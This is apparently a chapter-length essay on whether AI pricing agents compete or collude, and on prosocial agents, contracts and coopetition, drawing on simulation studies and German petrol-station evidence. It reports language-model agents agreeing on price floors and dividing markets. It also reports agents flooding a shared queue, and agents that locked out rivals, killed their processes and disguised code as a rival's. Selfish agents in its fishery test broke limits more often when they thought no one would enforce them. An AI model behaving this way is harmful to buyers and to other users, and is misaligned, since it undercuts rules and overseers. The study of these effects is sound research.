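Buyers benefit from sellers' self-interest only if the sellers actually compete. The experiment that made many economists doubt that pricing programs compete is now dated. Calvano and colleagues published it in 2020 and chose to use Q-learning, which they knew was slow.

The threat of punishment can lead even a selfish seller to keep its price high. Suppose the two sellers in the worked market each make 3 units and earn 18 per period. One of them could make 4.5 units instead and earn 20.25 for a single period. If its rival then went back to competing, both would earn 16 per period, 2 less than before. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of this would cost the cheater 3.7, more than the 2.25 it gained, so even a short punishment can deter cheating.

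Nobody programmed such threats into Calvano's agents, and the agents couldn't communicate. They learned in roughly these steps:

1. Each agent could charge any of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its table covered all 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous period, which made 3,375 cells.
2. At first, both agents priced mostly at random. Nothing an agent does can influence a rival that prices at random, so it had no reason to refrain from undercutting.
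3. As random trials became rarer, each agent's price came to depend on the previous period's prices. If the rival tended to follow an undercut with a low price of its own, the cell for undercutting lost value.
4. High prices that neither agent undercut kept paying well, so their cells kept high values and the agents stopped trying anything else.

Prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level, and the sellers obtained about 85% of the possible profit gain. With three or four sellers, collusion was weaker but still substantial. To find out what sustained the high prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for one period. Its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts.

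Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of agents that had trained together for two million periods. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs. The average drop was from 1.775 to about 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. In 1,006 pairs, prices went back to their old pattern, and in 92% of pairs the price cut didn't pay. Up to this point, the results agree with Calvano's. Further tests on the same pairs suggest that the price drop was not a punishment:

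- When the researchers forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price also dropped, in 960 of the pairs.
- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.
- The researchers calculated the best way to exploit each rival. It would have raised profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the pairs at least one agent could have gained by changing its strategy.

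On this account, the agents would profit from undercutting each other but don't, because they have stopped experimenting. Buyers pay the high price whether or not this account is right. But the high price depends on which agents are paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs without further learning, the price-based collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

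### High prices without threats

Something other than threats may keep prices up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza study Q-learners that have no memory of past play, so they can't punish each other. In their example, two players have $2 each and can put it into a pool. The pool grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With a factor of 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two self-interested players should keep their money, yet the learners contribute most of the time.

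They do so because an agent updates its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. While both agents contribute, each one's estimate for contributing reflects a partner that also contributes. Occasionally an agent experiments by keeping its money and gets $3.80, so its estimate for keeping rises until it switches. Its partner's contributions now pay badly, so the partner soon switches too. Both now earn $2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for contributing have hardly changed, because neither has contributed much since the switch. Contributing looks better again, so both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling." The agents experiment independently, but their errors match because each one's payoff depends on what both do.

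More experimentation can break the cycle. For two agents that start with the same estimates, the paper proves that the cooperative state disappears once the share of random choices reaches 1 − √((2 − g)/g), where g is the growth factor. That share is 18% when g is 1.2 and 67% when g is 1.8. The cycle also disappears if agents update all their estimates at the same speed, for instance by working out what the action they didn't take would have earned. The same cycle can keep sellers' prices high. In auctions for advertising keywords, it can lead bidders to divide the market, with each bidding only on the keywords it values most.

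*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) describes another way prices can rise above the competitive level, using a simulated financial market. One trader sets how strongly each trade moves the price, and the other chooses how much to buy or sell. Both hold cash and stock, and each gradually adjusts its strategy to increase its own wealth in the next round. Because they value their stock at the market price, both gain when the price rises. They converge on strategies that push the price ever further above the competitive benchmark, although neither threatens the other or considers the other's payoff.

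Foscari and colleagues also prove that collusion maximises "social welfare" in their model, which they define as the two traders' total wealth at market prices. That definition leaves out anyone who later has to buy the stock at the inflated price. It also counts paper gains as real, so the result is better evidence about where simple learners can end up than about whether anyone benefits.

Bichler and colleagues observed high prices when two sellers used copies of UCB, a learning algorithm that favours options that might still turn out to be good. The sellers offered identical products, the seller with the lower price won every customer, and each algorithm learned only from its own profit. Even so, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1). Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) also reports findings that even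 simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive. The article explains that US law has long relied on banning secret deals between sellers, but learning programs can raise prices without such a deal.

### Language-model sellers

Language models have been trained on text about price wars before they set any prices. Fish and colleagues ran their two-seller market with GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts instructed the agents to explore different strategies. The first also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were considerably higher with the first, sometimes exceeding even the monopoly price, and total profit came close to its maximum.

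The agents behaved as if they rewarded and punished each other. On average, an agent lowered its price after its rival did and raised it after its rival did, and the response faded over several periods. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish's test with replaced plans showed that concern about price wars does raise prices, but this concern is probably only part of the explanation.

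Every seller in that experiment used the same model, but Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, let sellers use different ones. Each of the four sellers in a market used the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. Lee tested eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each and no communication between sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for seven of the combinations. The buyers' score is 0 if they do as well as under a monopoly and 1 if they do as well as under competition.

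| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Buyers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The GPT market has the highest price but the lowest profit index. In most runs, its sellers drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 Gemini runs, where all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the sellers described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. An agent that believes it is cooperating can therefore hold a price so high that everyone, including the agent,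 is worse off.

Sellers in Lee's markets also rarely punished undercutting. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit-gain index of 0.87, against Gemini's 0.59. So the sellers that kept the price up gained less from it than those that followed just below. A regulator who looks for the firm with the largest gain could miss the one that set the price.

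Sellers that can talk to each other can agree on prices directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each sought only their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without a direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

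Anthropic considers both cases collusion. The agreement on price floors is hard to interpret any other way, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices were. It notes that copies of one model tend to act alike, which can eliminate competition. The same tendency can ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

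Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested language-model agents that chose how much of several goods to produce. The agents divided the goods between them, although no one had told them to and they couldn't communicate. Lee adds that each firm withdrew from the market for the good its rival could make more cheaply. This lowers production costs, but it leaves buyers of each good with a single seller.

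### Evidence from German petrol stations

Simulations can't show how much real customers pay. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. To separate the software's effect from any existing differences between stations that adopted it and those that didn't, they used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters.

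In a working-paper version, Assad reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations that had a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one station adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. Better forecasts of demand would probably have helped stations without competitors too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

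The margins also rose gradually over about two years, as one would expect if the programs were learning. But the researchers inferred from prices which sellers had adopted the software and could not inspect it, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to avoid price cuts or followed rules its designers had written.

Some evidence comes from other markets. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who documented pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion without an agreement. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, but firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy such tools. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) concludes that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning programs pose outside the markets with documented cases.

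### Three objections to the experiments

Critics object that the programs learn too slowly to matter. Calvano's sellers needed around a million periods, which would take 114 years in the German petrol market, where prices changed about once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reduces this to 50,000 periods, or about six years, with a newer method, soft actor-critic. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so learning about one price also changes a program's estimates for similar prices. High prices were best responses to each other in only 36% of the simulations, but in the rest, a seller that deviated for one period usually gained only hundredths of a percent.

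Sellers could avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulation beforehand. But the rematching test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggests that much of what Q-learners learn about keeping prices high is useless against an unfamiliar rival. The objection therefore still applies to Q-learners, but it is much weaker for language models, which need no training in the market. The 300 periods in Fish's experiment would take less than two weeks at one price per hour, and in most of Lee's markets the runs that settled did so within about 30 periods.

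Another objection is that the settings are too uniform, because most experiments match a program with a copy of itself. Calvano and colleagues also found collusion between sellers with different costs or demand, but all their sellers used the same kind of program. Lee's results partly support the objection. With one seller of each model, half of the runs ended near the competitive price, and buyers did almost as well as under competition.

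But variety alone didn't protect buyers. The profit-gain index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both largely stopped reacting once prices had settled, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Each combination was run 20 times, so the effects of most individual mixtures are uncertain, and new models may behave differently.

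The last objection is that researchers pick the programs and settings that produce collusion. Bichler and colleagues provide the strongest support for it. They tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learners, including each with a copy of itself, and gave each learner one fixed configuration. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 markets. The sellers offered identical products, which makes undercutting especially rewarding, but one of the learners, PPO, also moved towards competitive prices when products differed.

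Language-model sellers were less predictable in the same study. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high, even though the cheapest seller took every customer. Agents that worked from a summary moved towards competition when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other learned to stay just below it. Details that look like technical choices can therefore affect what customers pay.

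Businesses choose their settings deliberately too. A firm that compares several pricing tools will favour the one that earns the most, and in a market with few sellers that may be the one that avoids price wars. Fish's two prompts show that ordinary-sounding business advice can be enough to produce this behaviour. The three objections therefore weaken any claim that learning agents always collude, but the evidence supports the more limited claim that self-interested agents sometimes fail to compete, especially when there are few of them and they see each other's prices. For supporters of competition, this is a reason to protect rivalry with rules, since an agent that deliberately gives weight to its rivals' profits would also raise prices.

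### Where there are no prices

The case for competition is much weaker where nobody pays for what they use. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. To get their own jobs through, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

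Each extra request slightly improved the sender's chances and slowed the system for everyone else. This violates the first condition of the welfare theorem, because the agents harmed each other without paying for it. More competitors would have made the problem worse, as more herders would on the shared pasture. A fee for each request, similar to the auctions that Tomašev and colleagues propose, could make senders pay for the harm.

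Anthropic suggests another remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on common practices, but cautions that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model cooperates. The forum would let queue users agree to hold back, as the private channel let the sellers do. The sellers' agreement raised prices for customers, but an agreement among queue users would allow more jobs to get done.

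Agents used a forum to do useful work together when Anthropic asked 45 of them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and specialised, and their cooperation harmed no customers. The group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents working separately. This comparison overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the group used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two approaches used a similar amount of computation per flaw. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so each found many that the other missed.

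Rivalry can also destroy the thing agents are fighting over. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model had to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's processes and disguised their own code as a rival's. No price or rule determined whose version should stand. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out.

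## The case for agents that care about others' payoffs

A fee for each request might have stopped the agents from flooding the job queue, but someone would have had to foresee the problem and set the fee. Supporters of prosocial agents consider this difficulty typical. They argue that nobody can write a rule for every way one agent might harm another, so agents need their own reason to avoid causing harm.

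*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty while hundreds of people fail to get one, even though each system does what its owner asked. A booking platform could then ban phantom bookings, but the systems would keep adapting, and their next tactic might fall outside the ban. A system that gave weight to other diners' losses would have a reason not to make phantom bookings in the first place.

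### How much an agent has to care

Apt and Schäfer measure how much concern for others a game requires. Each agent adds a multiple of the group's total payoff to its own payoff, and the game's "selfishness level" is the smallest multiple at which the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1, while the group's total falls from 6 to 4. The selfishness level is the gain divided by the fall in the total, or 1/2, which is the same threshold as a cooperation weight of 1/3. The weight also follows directly from

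w = gain to the agent that deviates / loss to the others = (4 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

Adding 10 to every payoff, which cut the price of anarchy from 3 to 1.18, leaves the threshold unchanged.

Agents in larger groups can need either more or less concern for others before they cooperate. Suppose each cooperator pays 1 to give every other agent 2. The threshold is 1/2 for two agents but only 1/20 for eleven, because each act of cooperation helps ten others. If agents instead pay into a pool that doubles and is split equally, the threshold is 1/3 for four agents and approaches 1/2 as the group grows, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its own money.

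For the shared pasture, the selfishness level is infinite, so only full cooperation (w = 1) makes the best outcome an exact equilibrium. When each herder has three animals, one who adds a tiny fraction of an animal gains almost exactly what the other loses. But a weight of one half brings the joint payoff to 35.3 out of 36. If herders can add only whole animals, a fourth animal raises its owner's payoff by 2 and reduces the other's by 3, so a weight of 2/3 is enough to make the best outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer also find an infinite level for rival sellers, but there the best outcome counts only the sellers' profits, and buyers benefit when the sellers fall short of it.

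A weight above the threshold doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because a worse equilibrium may also exist. If the lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets −1 instead of 0, an agent facing a cooperator cooperates once its weight exceeds 1/4, but an agent facing a defector cooperates only once its weight exceeds 2/3. Between those weights the game is a stag hunt, and two fairly prosocial agents can stay in mutual defection. Trivedi and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as the process by which a group settles on a good equilibrium, and they want designers to build institutions as well as agents.

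Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for thresholds in games too complex to solve on paper. They trained reinforcement learners to pursue their own rewards, then had them exchange a growing share of those rewards, which has the same effect as raising w. In one game with seven agents, the group's reward changed as follows:

| Approximate weight w | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
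|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group reward | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |

The reward nearly doubled as the weight rose from 0.33 to 0.4, and higher weights did not increase it further. But the agents continued training as the weight rose, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. Each average covers only five training runs, and results varied widely between runs at the two lowest weights.

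These learners took account of one another only because an agreement made them share rewards. A rule can thus have the same effect as goodwill if its enforcer can observe what each agent earns. The case for building goodwill into the agents depends on situations where the enforcer can't observe enough.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and compares them to the reward functions that designers give machines. People can rely on structures outside the contract to fill the gaps, and the paper proposes research on AI that can do the same. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that real applications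 are too complex for anyone to specify the right reward for every possible output.

Both papers are about the relationship between an AI system and the people it serves. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to agents that deal with each other, and their example is two firms' agents working on one software project. Suppose a contract can check whether each agent contributes but not how hard it works. The payoffs below follow the method Huang and colleagues used to build their test games, and assume both agents contribute.

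| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| A works hard | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| A slacks | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Without a contract, self-interested agents both withhold their contributions and get −2 each. A contract that compels both to contribute greatly improves on this, but it can't secure the best total of 20, because when both work hard, either can get 12 instead of 10 by slacking. In the best equilibrium, one works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 19. Fines or bonuses for contributing don't help, because both agents contribute whether they work hard or slack, so the payments are the same either way.

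A prosocial agent also counts its partner's payoff. Slacking raises its own payoff by 2 and lowers its partner's by 3, so it works hard if it gives its partner's payoff more than 2/3 the weight of its own.

The general theorem reaches its conclusion in these steps:

1. The agents may face many different situations, each with its own best outcome for the group.
2. A contract distinguishes only coarse categories of situation and applies the same terms throughout each category.
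3. In some categories, no single combination of actions is best throughout. Huang and colleagues call these categories "incontractible".
4. By assumption, every available contract fails somewhere in these categories: with some positive probability, the agents face a situation in which the best outcome isn't an equilibrium for self-interested agents.
5. In those situations, even the best equilibrium falls short. Averaged over all situations, the loss is at least the probability of the rarest situation times the smallest loss from missing a best outcome.
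6. If the agents' shared weight is high enough, the best outcome can become an equilibrium in every situation, provided that the agents themselves can tell which situation they are in.

The fourth step is the key assumption, because incontractible categories alone would not be enough to produce a loss. Suppose both agents should work on the website in some weeks and on the app in others, and the contract can't be written to distinguish those weeks. If both choices are equilibria, self-interested agents who know which week it is can still choose correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore have to assume that every contract fails in some situation, and the loss follows almost directly from that assumption.

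They support the assumption by describing two conditions under which contracts fail: a tempting defection leaves no evidence the contract can use, or the temptation exceeds the largest penalty the contract can impose. In the software project, the temptation to slack is 2, so if someone could prove slacking, a fine of 3 would deter it, but a fine of 1 would not.

The theorem would not hold if contracts could impose unlimited payments based on outcomes. Suppose a contract can't depend on effort but can depend on what each firm earns, net of the cost of its effort. It could then split the total earnings equally. Each firm would get 10 if both agents worked hard and 9.5 if one slacked, so even self-interested agents would both work hard. Fining both firms heavily whenever the total fell below 20 would also make it an equilibrium for both agents to work hard. Huang and colleagues accept that their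 result doesn't cover such payments. In practice, firms can hide their costs, and no firm can pay unlimited fines.

Huang and colleagues also discuss an older objection from Maskin and Tirole, who argued in 1999 that people don't need to describe future events in advance if they can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that real parties can meet these conditions. Huang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate the loss. In the conference abstract, they wrote "common" instead, which makes the claim weaker and fits the proof better.

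Contracts perform very well when they can be based on enough information. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), separate learners could agree on payments that depended on their actions. In the more complex games, these learners achieved at least as much group reward as jointly trained agents in every case except a mild dilemma with two agents and plentiful resources. Contracts are only one kind of institution, and *CoopEval* (2026) tests others, such as mediators.

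### Tests with language models

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In 27,000 one-shot games, the agents were told to maximise their own payoff ("selfish"), told to maximise the group's total ("prosocial"), or given neither instruction ("unprompted"). They played with no contract, with a contract that nobody enforced, or with one that a separate model turned into code and a program then enforced.

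Half of the games were ordinary prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. The other half added a hidden choice between high and low effort, as in the software project. The table gives the percentage of these extended games in which the agents reached the highest possible joint payoff, averaged over the five models.

| Extended game | Contract | Selfish | Unprompted | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
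| Prisoner's dilemma | Unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt | None | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt | Unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt | Enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Prosocial agents hardly needed a contract, while selfish agents fell far short even with an enforced one. In the ordinary games, where the contract could observe every choice, the gap between the two groups under enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This supports the theoretical claim that contracts fail because of what they can't observe.

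Percentages such as 38.9% understate how useful enforced contracts were, because only an exact optimum counts. In the software project, a total of 19 out of 20 would count as a failure, just as −4 would. Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated visibly 82% of the time in the extended prisoner's dilemma, but earned only 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. In the stag hunt, the figures were 98% and 87%.

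The results for agents that were not told to value the group's payoff are harder to reconcile with this argument. These agents still reached the best total in about nine games out of ten after making an agreement that nobody enforced and that could not mention effort. Ordinary models may therefore need a chance to make promises more than they need new values. But at least one of the published prompts tells agents to honour their commitment, so some of this cooperation may be obedience.

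Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gives to others' payoffs when it has neither a contract nor instructions about whose payoff to maximise. They used the ordinary games and a statistical model in which agents choose better-paying actions more often, but not always. Four of the five models appeared purely self-interested or close to it. GPT-5.4's estimate corresponds to a cooperation weight of about 0.1, though the data are consistent with zero. The estimates for GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok and Gemma were zero. The data for GPT-5.4 Mini suggested spite, which would be a negative weight, but the method didn't allow negative weights.

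The exception was GPT-4o, with a weight of about 0.8. It was also the only one of the five models that doesn't reason at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models cooperate less in a game about contributing to a public good. But these weights may not be fixed traits, since the four models with estimates near zero reached the best total payoff in 59% to 100% of extended prisoner's dilemmas after making an unenforced agreement.

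### The shared fishery

The one-shot games leave out what happens when agents can ruin a resource over time. Huang and colleagues therefore ran 900 simulations of a lake shared by five agents. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake always refills and the group catches 600 tons in a year. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. In a second version, the stock grows by a factor of either 1.5 or 2.5, chosen at random.

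The number of prosocial agents ranged from none to all five, and the rest were selfish. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones had these average effects:

- The total catch rose by about 120 tons.
- The fishery lasted about four months longer.
- The share of individual catches above the sustainable limit fell by 31 percentage points.
- The equality score rose by 0.06.

Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. With steady regrowth, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons compared with no contract, because agents often set their limits far too low. One contract allowed each agent only 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When an enforced contract was clearly wasteful, agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

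The theorem doesn't explain these losses. With steady regrowth, a simple limit of 10 tons each would have secured the full 600, so the losses there came from badly drafted rules. Random regrowth doesn't test the theorem cleanly either, because it happens after the agents have fished, and a prosocial agent can't foresee it any better than a contract's drafter can. The fishery is better evidence for the practical claim that agents who want the group to do well can manage with poorer rules.

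Rules still affected what selfish agents tried to do. In a small additional test, selfish Grok agents faced a fixed limit of 3 tons. They tried to exceed it in 51% of their decisions when they believed it would be enforced and in 85% when they believed it would not be.

### Prosocial agents as sellers

The experiments can't show that full cooperation is better than partial cooperation, because they compare only the two extremes. Prosocial agents were told to maximise the group's total, and no agent gave others' payoffs an intermediate weight. The fishery mixed the two types, but a group of three prosocial and two selfish agents is different from five agents that each care somewhat. Under the recipe for the extended games, any weight above 2/3 should be enough to prevent slacking once a contract has secured the visible contributions.

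Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome with the highest total in these games was also the fairest, so no agent had to choose between the group's total and an equal division. They also warn that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group.

The games don't include anyone outside the group of agents, which is their most important omission for markets. The fishery, for example, has no customers who pay more when the agents catch less. If two sellers received the same instruction to maximise their group's total, and the group included only the sellers, they would charge the monopoly price. Language-model sellers can move towards that price even without such an instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three patient sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price.

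The result changes if the sellers also value their buyers' gains. In the worked market with two sellers, each seller makes 12/(3 + w) units when it gives weight w to its rival's payoff alone, so output falls as w rises. If each seller gives the same weight to the buyers' gains as well, it makes 12/(3 − w) units, and output rises with w.

| Weight w | Total surplus, rival only | Total surplus, rival and buyers | Joint profit, rival and buyers |
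|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 69.1 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 54 | 72 | 0 |

Caring about others lowers total surplus in one case and raises it in the other, so a builder has to decide first whose payoffs the agents should consider, and then how much weight to give them. With full weight on everyone's payoffs, the sellers earn nothing. A weight of one half achieves most of the possible improvement and still leaves the sellers a profit.

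*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests sellers that value their buyers' payoffs. Four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1, trade in a market that resembles car repair. Each buyer has a big or a small problem and can't tell which. A repair is worth 10 to the buyer. The thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and always works, while the cheap one costs 2 and fixes only small problems. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem, or by charging the high price for the cheap treatment.

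The table gives average results over 16 rounds with no restrictions on the sellers' behaviour. The highest possible total is 384, and buyers who never entered the market would earn 102 between them.

| Sellers' goal | Buyers' income | Sellers' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, buyers can't recognise sellers | 160 | 84 | 244 |
| Own payoff, buyers can recognise sellers | 55 | 100 | 155 |
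| Combined payoff of seller and buyer | 405 | −60 | 345 |

Self-interested sellers almost always planned to cheat. Letting buyers recognise them from earlier rounds didn't help, because buyers kept choosing low prices over honest sellers. Sellers that maximised the sum of their own and the buyers' payoffs rarely cheated, and that sum rose to 90% of the maximum, but they lost money. A price only moves money from buyer to seller, so a seller with this goal has no reason to charge enough to cover its costs. Erlei and Meub note that real sellers couldn't sustain such losses.

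Sellers instructed to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer also rarely gave too little treatment, although they often gave too much. The total was again between 340 and 350, and it was divided slightly more equally.

In a single-round version of the market, a legal rule that made sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem also brought in every buyer, even when the sellers were selfish. Those sellers still overcharged, but this only shifted money from buyers to sellers. Such a rule requires proof that a seller left the problem unsolved through fraud or negligence, and Erlei and Meub point out that this proof is often impossible to obtain.

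## The case for cooperating in some activities and competing in others

Sellers overcharge their buyers if they give weight only to each other's profits, and can't cover their own costs if they give full weight to their buyers' gains. Supporters of coopetition conclude that no single weight suits everything two firms do. They think an agent should cooperate with a rival where the two can create value that neither could create alone, and then compete over who gets it. The two retailers' agents would pool their order records to improve their forecasts, which would leave both shops with less unsold stock. They would keep undercutting each other, which would pass part of the saving on to customers.

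Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularized the idea in their 1996 book *Co-opetition*, which compares business to baking a pie together and then competing for the slices. In one of their examples, a card game, a professor holds 26 black cards and each of 26 students holds one red card. Every pair of a black and a red card earns $100, so the cards are worth $2,600. Each student is needed for one pair and can bargain for about half of its value, which leaves the professor with about $1,300. If the professor burns three black cards, the total falls to $2,300, but three students will be left without a partner, so no single student is indispensable. The professor can then demand $90 per pair and earn $2,070. Competing for a larger share can thus reduce the total, which is why supporters of coopetition want rivals to cooperate in creating value.

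Rivals that compete in every activity solve the same problems twice and withhold data that would have helped both. If they cooperate in every activity, they lose the pressure to pass savings on to buyers. Cooperating in some activities and competing in others could preserve both the gains from working together and the pressure to lower prices. This doesn't require goodwill, since a firm may join a research project purely for its own profit.

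### Common interest and conflict in the same game

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest part, in which both players get the same payoff, and a zero-sum part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors. Each chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. In the common-interest part, each vendor gets the average of their two profits, and in the zero-sum part, each gets their own profit minus that average.

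| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Profits | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Self-interested vendors both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. They could earn $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport, but vendor 2 would then get $80 instead of $100. Kalai and Kalai's solution splits the game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part, then adds the payoffs from each. The best outcome of the common-interest part gives each vendor $340. In the zero-sum part, both vendors would choose the beach, so vendor 1 gains $100 and vendor 2 loses $100. The final payoffs are therefore $440 and $240. To reach them, vendor 2 goes to the airport and vendor 1 pays it $160, which leaves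 each $140 better off than under competition.

The same split explains why agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that defects loses 1 in the common-interest part but gains 2 in the zero-sum part.

Kalai and Kalai's solution requires binding agreements and side payments, without which vendor 2 would stay at the beach. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula that extends the solution to more than two players. But the common-interest part covers only the players' own payoffs. If the two sellers in the worked market can each make 3 or 4 units, that part is highest when both make 3, which is the cartel outcome. The split therefore can't distinguish a useful joint project from a price agreement unless the model includes the buyers.

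### Joint research between competing sellers

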